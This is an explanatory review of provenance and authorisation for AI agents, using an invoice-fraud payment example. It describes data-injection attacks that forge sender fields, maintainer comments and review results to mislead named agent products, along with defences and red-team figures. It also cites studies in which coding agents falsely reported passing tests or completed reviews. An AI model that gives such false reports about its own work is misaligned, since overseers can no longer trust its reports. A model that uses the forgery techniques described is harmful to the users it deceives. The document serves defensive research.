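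Label checks let agents finish more tasks without needing approval. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every important action finished 24.3% of tasks this way, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, finished 59.1%.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. This is convenient for a colleague's to-do list but dangerous for the email about new bank details, because one mistaken click would make the thief's account number trusted. For payments, it would be safer to ask the user to approve the specific account after someone has phoned the supplier. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their security results that the user would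 stop a harmful action, but they acknowledge that frequent requests make people approve without looking.

### The work of writing policies

Someone has to decide which channels count as trusted and which fields need protection. Santos-Grueiro's policies for 24 kinds of action, for example, covered 149 fields and needed 141 tests of the code that checks values. An audit produced 18 findings, half of them serious, including that the system accepted approvals in ordinary language. A mistake of that kind, or an action that bypasses the check, can defeat the whole system.

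This takes real work, but a company can do it in stages. It could start with the bank tool, which has few fields and is already covered by company rules about who may change an account number, and leave agents that only draft reports for later. If a company can't say who may change a supplier's bank details, no software will fix that.

### Labels between companies

Inside one company, the same software can carry labels from the mail agent to the payments agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents by restricting what they may send one another. CaMeL's planner writes its program before it sees any output, so the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool for the system to complete a reasonable share of tasks. Writing these descriptions takes modest effort for a company's own tools but is harder for an outside agent that answers in free text.

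When a message comes from another company, its label is only a claim, because the recipient can't see how the sender chose it. A supplier's agent could label its message "trusted", for example, and the customer couldn't check why. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no participant can evaluate the combined system alone, and suggests joint testing in a shared environment. Signing the label would prove who attached it, but not that the sender's software had tracked the data properly.

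The cautious solution is to discard incoming labels and treat everything from outside as untrusted. Santos-Grueiro's system applies this rule whenever text passes to another agent that can take actions. The customer can then raise the label on particular fields using evidence it can check itself. For example, it can raise the label on an account number if the message containing it is signed with the supplier's known key. The customer also doesn't need the bank's cooperation, because its own software can refuse the payment before the request leaves the company.

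## Does knowing the sender show that a message is true or authorised?

A customer can check who signed a message from another company's agent, but engineers disagree about how useful that check is. Supporters point out that it keeps strangers out and lets the recipient hold a known sender responsible. Critics reply that an agent deceived by a thief's email will use its own valid key to sign a message containing the thief's account number. Both points are correct, but the two sides disagree about whether accountability is enough when the sender is a program that can be wrong and can move money within seconds.

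### Accountability after the fact

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a 2026 internet standard, provides more accountability than an ordinary signature. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how it works for software suppliers. A supplier signs a statement, such as a list of a program's components, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its published rules, adds the statement to an append-only log, and returns a receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's key can use the receipt to confirm that the statement is in the log.

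Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest supplier can still register a false statement. But the supplier can't later deny or delete it, so a supplier that cares about its reputation has a reason to check a statement before signing it.

Knowing who sent a message works well when the harm can be put right after an investigation and someone can be made to pay for it. A customer who holds a supplier's signed message with the wrong account number has good evidence in a dispute over who bears the loss. The threat of exposure may also lead a company to supervise its agents better. However, it doesn't stop a deceived agent at the moment of signing, and a log entry doesn't by itself recover a lost £48,000.

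### Agents' reports about their own work

Agents also make false statements when nobody is attacking them. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from coding agents to developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it had tested the previous version, and the new one had not yet started.

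Agents also report work they never did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' claims with their session logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" after twelve actions, none of which ran a test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't disclose the gap.

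These figures come from programming, so the rates may differ for agents that handle payments. But they show that a recipient can't treat an agent's account of its own actions as a record of what it did, even if the signature is valid and nobody has hijacked the agent.

### Proof-Carrying Messages and a $120 refund

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), released in October 2026, is the most complete attempt to give the recipient something better than the sender's word. In the main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81 and makes three claims:

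- Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order.
- The refund tests passed.
- Agent A fetched the order from api.example.com.

With an ordinary signature, B would know only that A made these claims. In PCM, A attaches records that A could not have written:

1. Before each tool call, A asks the signer, a service outside A's control. The signer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision.
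2. A separate program, the executor, runs the important calls and reports their results directly to the signer. If A runs a call itself, the signer still records the result but marks it as A's own report.
3. The signer keeps these records in an append-only log.
4. A chooses the records that support its claims, and the signer signs the whole message, including the records.
5. B checks the message offline with the signer's public key, which it already holds.

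B can confirm that a record is in the log without having the whole log. The signer hashes every record, then combines the hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. If *a* and *b* are neighbouring hashes, the hash above them is SHA-256(0x01 ‖ *a* ‖ *b*). Any change to a record would change the root. The signer signs the root along with the number of records, *n*. For each record it cites, A sends an inclusion proof containing the neighbouring hash at each level, at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes in all (20 for a million records). B combines these with the record's own hash and checks that the result equals the signed root.

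B then gives each claim one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example: "the refund tests passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | An independent record establishes what the claim states | The executor ran the tests and they passed |
| Unproven | The evidence is missing, inconclusive or only the agent's own report | A ran the tests itself and reported a pass |
| Failed | The claim is malformed, or its evidence is invalid or doesn't support it | The executor ran the tests and they failed |

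B rejects a message if any of its claims fails. If a claim is merely unproven, B can still read the message but should treat that claim as A's word. A can't relabel its own report as an independent record, because the signer sets the mark that distinguishes the two.

Even an independent record can be misleading if the claim is badly worded. The command "pytest || true" reports success whether or not the tests pass, so PCM fails any claim based on it, even if the executor ran the command.

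Approvals need more care because agents name their own tool calls. A could name a request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and cite that approval for a refund. B therefore requires three linked records: the call that needed approval, the request to Alice, and Alice's answer. In an early draft, B itself also had to compare the approved amount with the requested one. Ghosh found in tests that a recipient that relied on the verdict alone would accept Alice's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one. PCM now lets A claim that an approval covers the current request, and B's software checks that claim.

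A's authority to ask for the refund comes from a separate grant, whose exact terms Alice approved. Nobody can approve a grant for their own agent, and a grant lasts at most 24 hours. In Ghosh's demonstration, B accepts the $120 refund but rejects one for $500, although Alice's approval is genuine in both cases.

### How many false messages each protocol accepted

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs of the signer, in which programs ran tests, fetched web pages, wrote files and asked for approvals. Of these, 712 were false in some way. Some cited a test that had never run, some used altered records, and others replayed an old message or widened a grant. Ghosh labelled each message according to what had happened, without using any protocol's verdict.

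| What the recipient checks | False messages accepted (of 712) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 | 100% |
| RFC 9421 signatures with replay checks | 682 | 95.8% |
| SCITT receipts | 550 | 77.2% |
| AP2 mandates | 504 | 70.8% |
| RFC 9421, SCITT and AP2 together | 365 | 51.3% |
| PCM | 10 | 1.4% |

RFC 9421 signatures caught only replays, because a sender can validly sign a lie. SCITT receipts exposed many altered or missing records. But SCITT has no rule for checking whether a genuine record supports the claim attached to it, so a sender could cite a real record of something else. AP2's signed mandates caught most false approvals and widened grants, but none of the 450 lies about tests, websites and files.

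The comparison favours PCM in several ways. Ghosh modelled the rival protocols from their specifications instead of running their software, and added them after seeing PCM's results. Ghosh also chose the kinds of lie, many of which concern claims that PCM's rules cover and the rivals' do not. AP2, for example, was designed to authorise purchases, so its inability to detect a false test report isn't a defect. PCM also got a second attempt after it accepted 23 of 687 lies in the first version of the benchmark. Ghosh fixed several flaws, added messages and ran it again. The final count of 10 may therefore understate how often PCM would accept lies that nobody has tried yet.

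The AP2 figure, by contrast, makes AP2 look better than it is. The model rejected 63 false approvals only because the test data lacked some values it needed. Counting those 63 approvals as accepted would raise AP2's total to 567.

Ghosh set four hypotheses before the first run, and two of them failed. PCM was supposed to accept no lies, but it accepted 10. It was also supposed to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had independent evidence, but it proved 76 of 78 (97.4%). In the other two cases, the agent had reached a website, but the site returned "page not found" and the executor recorded a failure. The remaining two hypotheses held. PCM marked all 72 claims that rested only on an agent's own report as unproven, and two separately written verifiers gave the same result on all 926 messages.

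PCM's low total also depends on what recipients do with unproven claims. PCM rejected 626 lies and accepted another 76 with a warning that something was unproven. A recipient that ignored the warnings would act on 86 false messages instead of 10.

The result for the three protocols together is the most informative because it depends more on their designs than on Ghosh's choice of lies. Even a recipient that runs all three protocols' checks has no rule linking a claim such as "the tests passed" to a record made by someone other than the sender.

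### Evidence that used to be true

All 10 lies that PCM accepted cited evidence that had been true but was out of date. In five, a set of tests passed, the code changed and the tests then failed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, a program wrote a file twice and the sender cited the first version. PCM correctly established that each cited event had happened, but not that nothing had changed since, partly because the sender chooses which records to disclose.

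A recipient can refuse evidence that is older than a set limit, or older than the last change it knows about. If it has the file, it can also compare the file's hash with the one in the claim. Only this last check fully rules out a later change. Ghosh has also designed a future version in which the sender must include every record between the claimed event and the message. This would add about a kilobyte per record and would still miss changes made outside the sender's session.

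Even very recent evidence can be out of date. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer systems, included a variant in which an outside process reintroduced the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent ran a test that happened to succeed before the fault returned, then reported that it had fixed the fault.

Approvals become outdated in the same way. *Approved Too Late* (2026) distinguishes between whether an action is acceptable when someone checks it and whether the approval is still valid when the action takes effect. If the finance director approves the supplier's invoice at 10:00 and learns at noon that the goods never arrived, a payment at 15:00 would still carry the director's genuine approval. PCM has no way to revoke a grant, so the company would have to block the payment by other means or wait for the grant to expire.

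If the payments agent refused to act whenever the invoice record had changed since the approval, it would block many harmless payments. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) give the example of a stored copy of data that has passed its checks and is ready for use. An audit note and a failed check both change the record's version number, but only the failed check makes the data unsafe. They propose instead checking the facts that govern an action at the moment it takes effect. For the invoice, code would confirm in the same step as the payment that the approval still stands, that the invoice is undisputed and unpaid, and that the account number still matches.

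These facts also have to match one another. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a rule requiring an approval to be live and to apply to the current version of whatever it covers. If code checks separately for a live approval and for the current version number, it may accept an approval of version 7 for a payment based on version 8.

### What it costs to trust the signer

With PCM, B no longer has to trust agent A, but it must trust the signer. One key signs the messages, the grants and the root of the log. Anyone who stole that key could forge Alice's approval and all the records that support it. Independent witnesses can countersign the log's root, which makes a forged history easier to detect, but they don't countersign messages or grants. B also relies on the executor. If the executor recorded a web request under the name of a command-line tool, a successful request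 could count as proof that tests had passed.

Trust in the signer is easiest to justify inside one company, which can run the signer on a machine that its agents can't reach. Between companies, the supplier may run the signer, and the customer has to decide whether to trust it. That signer could still protect the customer if an honest supplier's agent were hijacked, but would give little protection from a dishonest supplier.

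The running overhead is modest. A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times its size without the proof. Checking a message takes about a millisecond, though the sender may have to wait about a second for the signer to sign an up-to-date root. Routing every important tool call through the signer and an executor is probably a bigger burden, because a company would have to change how its agents work.

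PCM also covers only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved a call, that an agent reached a website and that it wrote a file. It doesn't cover a claim like "The supplier has changed its bank details". The log could prove that someone at the customer's company approved the change, but records of the agents' actions can't show who owns the new account, so someone still has to phone the supplier to check.

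### A true message from someone with no right to ask

An agent can be right about the facts without having the authority to act on them. Many agent systems don't check for that authority by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none checked by default whether a particular call was allowed, given the account number or amount in it.

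A payments agent needs its payment tool to do its job, so the framework permits it to use that tool. If an outsider gets the model to call the tool with the wrong account number, the call can still pass the framework's checks because the tool is permitted and the number is correctly formatted. The agent becomes a confused deputy. In Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration, a scripted model output requested that a merchant's payouts go to an attacker's account, and LangChain's default code made the change on a simulated payment system.

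Mellafe Zuvic's own tool, ScopeGate, refused the identical call because the attacker's account wasn't on a list of approved accounts. ScopeGate also checks that the company's policy covers the tool, that the amount is within a limit and, where needed, that the call carries a key to prevent accidental repeats. It refuses any call that doesn't pass every check. The list and limits have to come from outside the model, since text that can change the model's payment request could otherwise change the list too.

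In a test that closely resembles the invoice example, two inexpensive models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, received a subtle request to update payment details. Each attempted the unauthorised payout in all 10 trials. ScopeGate blocked every attempt and, in a separate check, allowed all 10 legitimate calls. It also stopped 48 prepared attempts to evade it, but only after a repair. An earlier version had accepted "NaN", the computer's value for "not a number", as an amount because NaN doesn't count as greater than the limit.

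These are small tests by the tool's author. The audit covered only default settings, so a careful developer may already have added similar checks. Neither ScopeGate nor a delegation chain can help if the thief's email persuades someone to approve the new account.

Permission can also depend on a task's purpose. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), an assistant reads a customer's record and asks another agent to write a note about it. The second agent needs the data for the note, but that doesn't entitle it to email the data to someone else. DelegateGuard ties each grant of permission to a purpose and to permitted operations and destinations. Code outside the model then checks every upload, email and memory write against the grant.

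A sender may lack the right to make a factual claim that influences an action, as well as the right to request one. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested agents that had to choose between two software packages. The publisher of "poolwarden" had added a false sentence to the package's description, saying that the developers of the other package, "connreef", had frozen it. The publisher used its own account and gave the agent no instructions. Connreef had a more recent release and 69 times as many weekly downloads, but the agent installed poolwarden.

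In 72 choices of this kind, the false claim succeeded every time. When the researchers attached a valid signature, it still succeeded 69 times, and in 36 replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved who had published poolwarden but gave no evidence about the state of connreef. Across 13 other models, the success rate ranged from 0% to 87.5%.

Louck and colleagues propose checking whether the speaker has "standing" to make the claim. Let *s* be the speaker, *u* the subject of the claim and *p* the kind of claim. The claim is admissible if

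*s* = *u* or *s* ∈ AUTHORITY(*p*)

where AUTHORITY(*p*) is the set of parties that the platform has designated to make claims of that kind. Poolwarden's publisher may describe poolwarden but not announce the end of connreef. Code can apply this rule without finding out whether connreef is really frozen.

A language model still has to find the claims in ordinary prose, and it can make mistakes. Two models that screened the same 600 pairs of real descriptions flagged eight between them and agreed on only two. Even so, removing flagged sentences stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. The attacks were artificial, and the rule doesn't stop a publisher from lying about its own package. It could also delete a true warning about a security flaw in someone else's package, unless the platform has authorised security researchers to publish such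 warnings.

In the invoice example, the rule would let the supplier state its own account number but not claim that the customer's finance director had approved the payment. The thief would not be entitled to do either. But the payments agent can apply the rule only if it receives the original speaker's identity along with the claim.

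## Do language models act on the source labels they are given?

Suppose the text about the new bank details does reach the payments agent with a correct label, "from: supplier, unverified". Software that enforces labels in code can refuse the payment however the model interprets the label. Many systems instead put the label in the context window and rely on the model to act on it. The model then has to work out which text the label covers and give that text less weight than the supplier record, and it can fail at either task. Ash, the agent in the Discord case, could compare user IDs but still obeyed an impostor in a new channel.

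Some researchers think training can make models act reliably on source labels. Critics reply that a label in the context window is only text, so an attacker can imitate it and a model can fail to act on it.

### Untrusted data mistaken for trusted data

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish two mistakes a model can make about an attacker's text. It can mistake the text for an instruction, as in ordinary prompt injection, or for trusted data, such as the sender's address that a mail program attaches to an email. They call attacks that cause the second mistake "agent data injection".

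Let *I* be the instructions from the developer and user, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text. The attacker can write an email or a comment, which adds *A* to *U*. In a successful instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if *A* belonged to the instructions:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* ‖ *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *A*, *T*, *U*)

In a successful data injection, it behaves almost as if *A* belonged to the trusted data:

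LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* ‖ *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* ‖ *A*, *U*)

An attacker has the same access in an instruction injection as in a data injection. An instruction injection makes the agent work on the attacker's task, while a data injection leaves it working on the user's task but relying on false facts. A filter for commands may therefore miss a data injection, and so may a checker that compares the agent's actions with the user's request.

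In the invoice example, the finance director might tell an agent to accept new bank details only from the supplier's registered address. The thief writes from another address but formats part of the email's body to look like a separate email from the registered address. The mail program correctly labels the one email it received, but the model reads it as two and attributes the new account number to the supplier.

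### Why a model misreads a boundary

Mail software often passes emails to a model as JSON, which uses quotation marks and brackets to show where each field begins and ends. If the body contains a quotation mark, the software puts a backslash before it so that a parser, which reads the format by fixed rules, treats it as an ordinary character. The parser therefore finds one email, no matter how many imitation fields the body contains.

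A language model interprets the text from patterns rather than applying those rules mechanically, so a marked-up name and address inside the body can look much like a real sender field. Even a loose imitation can work. When Choi and colleagues replaced JSON's quotation marks with dollar signs, the attack still succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 38.8% of cases, compared with 41.8% for quotation marks with backslashes.

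The tests covered six models from 2025 and used emails, calendars, GitHub comments and other data, with questions such as who wrote the first comment. On JSON, attacks succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, depending on the model. On web-page data, the success rate ranged from 33.3% against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% against GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. A complete fake record worked much better than a few loose fields, which succeeded in only 11.8% to 20.0% of cases on JSON.

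Removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from all untrusted text reduced the success rate of attacks on JSON to 3% or less, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths. The models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

A less destructive defence adds an unpredictable code to each field name, so that "sender" might become "sender_4k7q2p", and tells the model to trust only fields with that code. This also reduced the attack's success rate on JSON to 3% or less. On web pages, random identifiers stopped the attack completely unless the attacker guessed the right one. With a correct guess, the attack succeeded 60% to 100% of the time.

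### Products that accepted forged sources

The same weakness affected released products. Web agents typically number every item on a page and use those numbers to choose what to click. Choi and colleagues posted a product review that imitated a page item, which got Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser to click a button the attacker had chosen. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which used random identifiers.

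Three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, mistook an outsider's text for a maintainer's. The user asked each agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer had suggested on GitHub. An outsider had posted a comment containing an imitation of a maintainer's comment, and the agent ran the outsider's command. The agents also accepted a forged record of their own actions. The description of a proposed code change included what looked like the result of a completed review, so each agent merged harmful code it had never read.

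ChatGPT and Claude, connected to email, named a forged sender when the user asked who had written a message. Claude Code similarly attributed an ordinary member's text in a Slack channel to the administrator.

Human approval gave little protection. Claude Code asked before it installed the attacker's package, but it described the package as the maintainer's suggestion, so the user would have had to check GitHub to discover the mistake. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click but did not say which item it would click.

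OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. To carry out the attacks, an attacker must know the format in which an agent receives its data. An attacker can often learn this by running the agent on their own computer, but when the formatting happens on a company's servers, the researchers had to get the model to output the format.

### Defences against injected data

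To compare defences, Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and ran them alongside 935 existing instruction injections. Every agent used GPT-5.2. Injected instructions succeeded in between 0.0% and 0.7% of cases, even though the ordinary agent had no protection beyond the model's own training. Injected data did much better:

| Defence | What it does | Successful data injections |
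|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injected instructions in the input | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks that actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans before it reads untrusted data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Makes trusted fields hard to imitate | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without label checks | Keeps untrusted text away from the planning model | 25.0% |
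| CaMeL, normal mode | Adds label checks | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Prompt Guard detected none of the data injections. Random field names were less effective here than in the single-question tests because some attacks added a false item to a list. For example, an agent adding up transactions included the fake one even though it had the wrong code.

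CaMeL's normal mode performed poorly because a programming error dropped the label when its second model extracted a value from untrusted text. Strict mode stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the unprotected agent and 83.3% with random field names.

The contrast between instructions and data is large, but it may partly reflect the age of the attacks. AgentDojo's instruction injections date from 2024, so developers had time to train models against similar ones, whereas the data injections were new. Training models against forged records too might reduce the gap, although attackers could then try other layouts.

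### Changing only the source label

A model may read a label correctly and still give the labelled text too much weight. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* by changing only a statement's source marker. In one task, a customer wants to exchange an item, but a competing statement calls for the agent to cancel the order. The statement appears once marked as a trusted current record and once marked as an untrusted outside source. The prompt also includes a rule about which sources may determine the action.

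Across 450 tasks and five open models, changing the marker on a competing statement changed the model's choice of tool or argument in 5.4% of cases, compared with 1.7% for statements that supported the correct action. When the marker on a competing statement went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of answers went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong, so the untrusted marker helped overall.

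The error rates give a clearer picture of how much it helped:

| Model | No competing statement | Competing statement marked trusted | Competing statement marked untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 14.7% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 31.7% | 28.1% |
| All five | 6.7% | 12.2% | 9.5% |

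A competing statement raised the error rate by 5.5 percentage points when it was marked trusted and by 2.8 when it was marked untrusted. The untrusted label thus roughly halved the increase, though it made almost no difference for Qwen3-30B.

Liao and colleagues also measured influence that didn't change the final answer. For a correct answer made of several tokens, they calculated this score:

*v* = Σₜ [log *q*ₜ − log(1 − *q*ₜ)]

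Here *q*ₜ is the probability that the model gives to token *t* of the correct answer, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A higher *v* means stronger support for the answer. A competing statement lowered *v* by 2.08 when marked trusted and by 1.10 when marked untrusted, so the untrusted label again reduced the statement's effect by about half.

This remaining influence can matter when better evidence is missing. In a baggage task, the user had authorised two bags, while an old preference in the context was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. In 2.4% of comparisons, unauthorised information produced an error only after the valid evidence was removed.

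The payments agent could make the same mistake if the supplier record were unavailable. It might ignore the account number in the email every day for a year, then use it on the day the lookup fails. Ordinary code should stop the payment when the lookup fails, because the agent's past behavior doesn't show what it will do without the supplier record.

A written rule about sources reduced errors caused by untrusted competing statements from 14.9% to 9.5% overall. Mistral's rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, but DeepSeek's didn't improve.

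Every task in this stress test deliberately included conflicting information, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often agents fail in real work. The models were also fairly small, and the source marker was a line of text beside the statement, not information from a real mail or memory system. The experiment still isolates the effect of a label well because the statement, its position and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

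### A warning label that may have backfired

*We hardened an LLM agent* (Buchilin, 2026), a Substack article from May 2026, made the stronger claim that a provenance label can make a model easier to deceive. Buchilin tested an email system in which one agent saved useful material from incoming mail, another searched that material before sending emails, and a judge model reviewed each outgoing email. An attacker's email contained a supposed compliance document that required all outgoing mail to pass through an outside address. The first agent saved the document, and the judge later read it as background.

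Buchilin kept the attacker's text the same and ran each arrangement 10 times:

| What the judge received | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| The document without a label | 10% |
| The document with its sender and date | 40% |
| The document with a structured "untrusted external" label at the start | 60% |
| An instruction to ignore routing rules from outside | 0% |
| No retrieved documents | 0% |

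Another 130 trials compared forms of the warning. The structured label scored 55% at the start and 10% at the end. A note in plain English also scored 10%. Buchilin suggests that the formal label made the document look as if it had passed through an official intake process, so the judge trusted it more despite the warning.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Each group had 10 trials, so the rates of 60% and 10% represent six successes and one. If the label had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The later trials make the effect more credible, but they used the same attack on the same small system. Plain English also did no better than no label, so the results don't establish that a plain warning protects the judge.

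The finding fits with Louck and colleagues' software-package test, in which models cited a valid signature as a reason to believe a false claim. Even an accurate warning might raise the rate of harmful actions, so developers who put labels in prompts should test whether each label lowers it. An explicit rule about what outside documents may change seems safer than a label alone, as the rule also helped most of the models in Liao and colleagues' audit.

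### Training models to rank sources

The main argument for relying on models is that developers can train them to prioritize instructions by source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order the company trains into its models: system instructions first, then the developer's, the user's, and finally anything from a tool. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tried a three-level version in 2024 that used language models to grade the answers.

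Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the order as a rule for narrowing down acceptable responses. Let *B*ᵢ₋₁ be the set of responses still allowed after the model has considered the higher-ranking sources, and *C*ᵢ the set that the next source would accept. Then:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets share at least one response, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

If the system instructions allow payment only to accounts in the supplier record, and an email asks for payment to a new account, the model cannot satisfy both, so it should ignore the email's request.

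Training on IH-Challenge works like this:

1. Researchers write a simple high-ranking instruction, such as to answer only "yes" or "no", and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it.
2. An attacking model writes a lower-ranking message to make the trained model break the instruction. It tries the message, sees the result and revises it.
3. The trained model produces several responses, the program scores them, and training reinforces the obedient ones.
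4. Some requests look forbidden but are harmless, so a model that refuses everything loses marks.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test, but only from 88% to 91% on an outside test, CyberSecEval 2. The model also became slightly less pleasant to use, and its win rate in chat comparisons with the older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

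Choi and colleagues' experiment also supports this approach, because GPT-5.2 on its own resisted nearly all of the injected instructions. A company that relies on a well-trained model gets real protection without having to write a policy for every field.

### What the ranking leaves out

A ranking of four roles doesn't answer most questions about provenance, because it gives every email the rank of a tool result, whoever sent it. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents read many kinds of source but models learn fewer than five levels of trust, and that it is unclear whether this training extends to more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels and uses a larger training margin when the conflicting sources are further apart in rank.

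More levels wouldn't solve every problem, because the rule only settles conflicts between instructions. If the user only asks the agent to "pay invoice 1047", an account number in an email supplies a missing detail and doesn't conflict with the request. The developer would have to add an instruction about where account numbers may come from, and the model would have to identify the source correctly.

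Training can also make a forged label more effective. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that models learn to trust text in high-ranking roles, and that attacks exploit this trust by imitating the markers of those roles. Training can also partly counter this. Guo and colleagues' model became much better at resisting fake system messages, even though they had excluded such attacks from its training.

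### Attackers who keep trying

Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks can make it look safer than it is, because real attackers change their approach when an attack fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences and achieved substantial success rates against all of them, above 90% for most.

Guo and colleagues therefore paid 127 people to attack their models, with bonuses for success. The attackers, who could revise their messages as often as they liked, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, although they made more attempts per task against the trained version. When a second copy of the trained model also checked the responses, the success rate fell to 7.1%. The researchers then trained an attacking model against the improved one. Its success rate rose gradually, and more slowly with the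 second check in place.

In Anthropic's published results, as reported by VentureBeat, the success of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

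Results had improved greatly by July. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's test. But an analysis described by Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Both findings can be correct because a model may improve on one test and get worse on another.

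The browser result is impressive, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who can send thousands of emails could exploit a rate well below that. These tests also concern prompt injection in general, so a low attack success rate doesn't show how well a model handles a forged sender or weighs an unverified account number.

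### Testing labels with and without enforcement

A direct test would give the same models the same labelled messages and vary only what happens to the labels. For the payments agent, it could compare four versions:

| Version | What the model receives | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|
| No label | The messages alone | Nothing |
| Label | The messages and their correct sources | Nothing |
| Label and rule | The same, plus a rule about who may supply an account number | Nothing |
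| Enforcement | The same as "label and rule" | Refuses any account number from an unauthorised source |

Some messages would come from honest suppliers and others from attackers, who would have equal time to adapt to each version, including by forging labels inside their text. Researchers would count harmful payments, completed legitimate payments and requests for human approval. They would also ask the model who had supplied each account number, to tell whether it had misread the boundary and named the wrong source, or had named the right source but given the label too little weight and still paid the attacker.

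Choi and colleagues have run part of this test. Data injections succeeded in 25.0% of cases with CaMeL's label checks off and in none with strict checks, but the system completed far fewer tasks under strict checks. CaMeL keeps its labels outside the model, so the comparison doesn't measure how much labels the model could see would have helped.

If the version with a label and a rule allowed no more harmful payments than enforcement did, even after determined attacks, supporters of training would have a strong case for leaving such decisions to the model. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed, researchers would have to run about 3,000 representative attacks without any succeeding, and repeat the test when the model changed.
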